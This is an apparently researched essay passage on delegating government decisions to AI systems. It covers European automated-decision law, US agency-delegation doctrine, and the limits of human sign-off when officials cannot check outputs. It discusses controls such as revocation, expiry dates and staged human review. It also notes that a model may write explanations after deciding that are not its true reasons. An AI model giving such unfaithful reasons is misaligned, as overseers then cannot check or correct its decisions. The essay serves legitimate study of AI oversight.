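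His question is much less effective against an elected machine, because the voters made it boss. Engin and colleagues would reply that "authorisation is structurally a human relationship". But voters could authorise a machine by the same kind of vote that gives a government power. They can't meaningfully hold the machine responsible, though, so a person, such as the minister in charge, must still answer for what it does. This is a good reason to have an accountable human above the machine, but a weaker reason to require one in every decision.

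Volokh (2024), in a book review, finds a similar weakness in arguments against privatising public functions. Objections that critics present as fundamental often concern something that merely tends to accompany privatisation. Some objections to AI officials have the same weakness. Secret prompts, unannounced updates and dependence on a private company are serious problems, but a government could in principle fix all of them.

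It is harder to guarantee that voters could remove an elected machine, and this is a bigger problem than its not being human. Rost points out that delegating power to central banks and regulators works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. A vote on a machine is of little use to citizens who can't tell whether it governs well. Engin and colleagues add that a decision made now can close off choices for future citizens. If a country lets an AI system allocate housing for 12 years and stops training housing officials, voters may still have the right to dismiss the system but have nobody to replace it.

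### What European law already permits

German, French and EU law already restrict automated decisions, but none of them sets the limit by how well the machine performs.

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. With such a provision, software could renew a licence that the authority must grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria, but it could not decide whether to make an exception for a driver with an old conviction. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person raises and the software would miss.

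The German test does not necessarily exclude the most serious decisions from automation. The authorities must recognise anyone who qualifies as a refugee, so refusing asylum is not formally a matter of discretion, however much judgement it takes. But no law appears to authorise automated refusals, and applicants generally have a right to an interview.

The French Constitutional Council took a different approach in June 2018. In decision 2018-765 DC, it upheld a law that lets authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, on several conditions:

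- The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain its main features if they ask.
- People must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.
- The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person.

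The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

A French authority could therefore automate a taxi licence renewal, but apparently not if the software processed the driver's medical certificate. The authority could not automate most asylum refusals, because the claims usually involve religion, politics or other sensitive matters. A language model that is no longer being trained does not revise its own rules, so the restriction on self-learning algorithms might not cover it. But an authority would struggle to explain in detail how the model reached a particular answer, since even developers can rarely do this.

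Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions with the person's explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A member state can therefore automate many decisions by passing a law.

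The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a bank employee approve whatever the score suggests would therefore not be enough to avoid the article.

These rules cover only administrative decisions about individuals, so they do not apply to a declaration of war. Constitutions govern that decision, and France's requires parliament to authorise it. Their drafters could assume that members of parliament would be human. A country that wants to reserve this decision for humans could say so in its constitution now, while hardly anyone would object.

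### Delegating with standards, review and revocation

Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo draws lessons for AI from the way American law controls government agencies, which, like AI systems, may drift from the purpose they were given. Congress must give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1928, for example, the Supreme Court let the president adjust tariffs because Congress had told him to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. On questions of major importance, Congress must delegate very explicitly. By the same logic, a city could tell an AI system to rank buildings by fire risk for inspection, but an instruction to "make housing fair" would be too vague.

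Courts can review an agency's work without repeating it. In 1983, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the judges could see this without knowing how to design an airbag. Agencies must also give their true reasons rather than plausible ones they thought of later, and they usually have to let the public comment on proposed rules. For example, residents might tell the city that its fire-risk data leaves out illegally divided flats, which an AI system could not have learned from the data alone.

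The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to a model that writes its explanation after deciding. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes that research into how models work internally could eventually give more assurance than courts get from human agencies. Until then, governments will have to rely more on controls that don't require them to follow a model's reasoning. Rost argues that such controls weaken less than others as the gap in capability widens. For example, a parliament can narrow a system's powers or switch it off without understanding its arguments.

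Switching the system off must be a practical option. A city could have its staff decide one in every 20 licence cases from start to finish, which would preserve their skills and show how often they disagree with the system. It could also set an expiry date, so that the system loses its powers unless the council votes to renew them.

### When the person who signs cannot check

Suppose a law requires an official to sign every asylum refusal, and an AI system prepares 200 a day. Working eight hours without a break, the official has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little time to read the interview. The official therefore signs the refusals without making a decision in any useful sense. Engin and colleagues would also reject this arrangement, because they criticise reviews by people who lack the capacity or authority to contest the system's output.

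*The Accountability Horizon* models an office in which 20 elected officials and staff use four AI systems to draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse regulations and handle letters. In the model, responsibility can always be fully divided if the officials review every output before acting and the systems get no feedback from them in the same round of decisions. But the review is an assumption of the model, so the result doesn't show that 2.4 minutes is enough. If a system also learned which refusals officials were willing to sign, that would introduce feedback, and the result would hold only if the systems' autonomy stayed below a certain level.

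More time would help, but people also become complacent and lose concentration when a system is nearly always right. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* therefore proposes building human authority into particular stages of the work instead of relying on people to spot errors at the end. In an asylum case, the official could interview the woman and record whether her account was credible before seeing the system's recommendation. An official who only signs a finished refusal has no chance to steer the system, and Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, include steering AI agents among the main forms of oversight, alongside monitoring them in real time and auditing them afterwards.

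The signer can sometimes rely on other people to do the checking. A minister who approves a bridge may not understand the calculations, but can rely on two teams of engineers who worked separately. A president deciding whether to go to war can't inspect the enemy's missile sites, but can ask for evidence from independent sources. This protection disappears if the intelligence summary, the casualty forecast and the legal opinion all come from the same AI model, because one error could affect all three.

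The signer must also be free to refuse without damaging their career. Otherwise, the signature mostly provides someone to blame. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The asylum officer with 2.4 minutes per case would be in this position. The signature would formally close the responsibility gap, but it would make the wrong person responsible, since the minister set the pace.

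For minor decisions, requiring fewer human signatures can improve human judgement. Suppose a city's officials have 250 hours a year to spend on 20,000 taxi licence renewals. If they must sign every one, they have 45 seconds for each. If software approves the straightforward cases and sends officials only the 500 applications it would refuse, they have half an hour for each.
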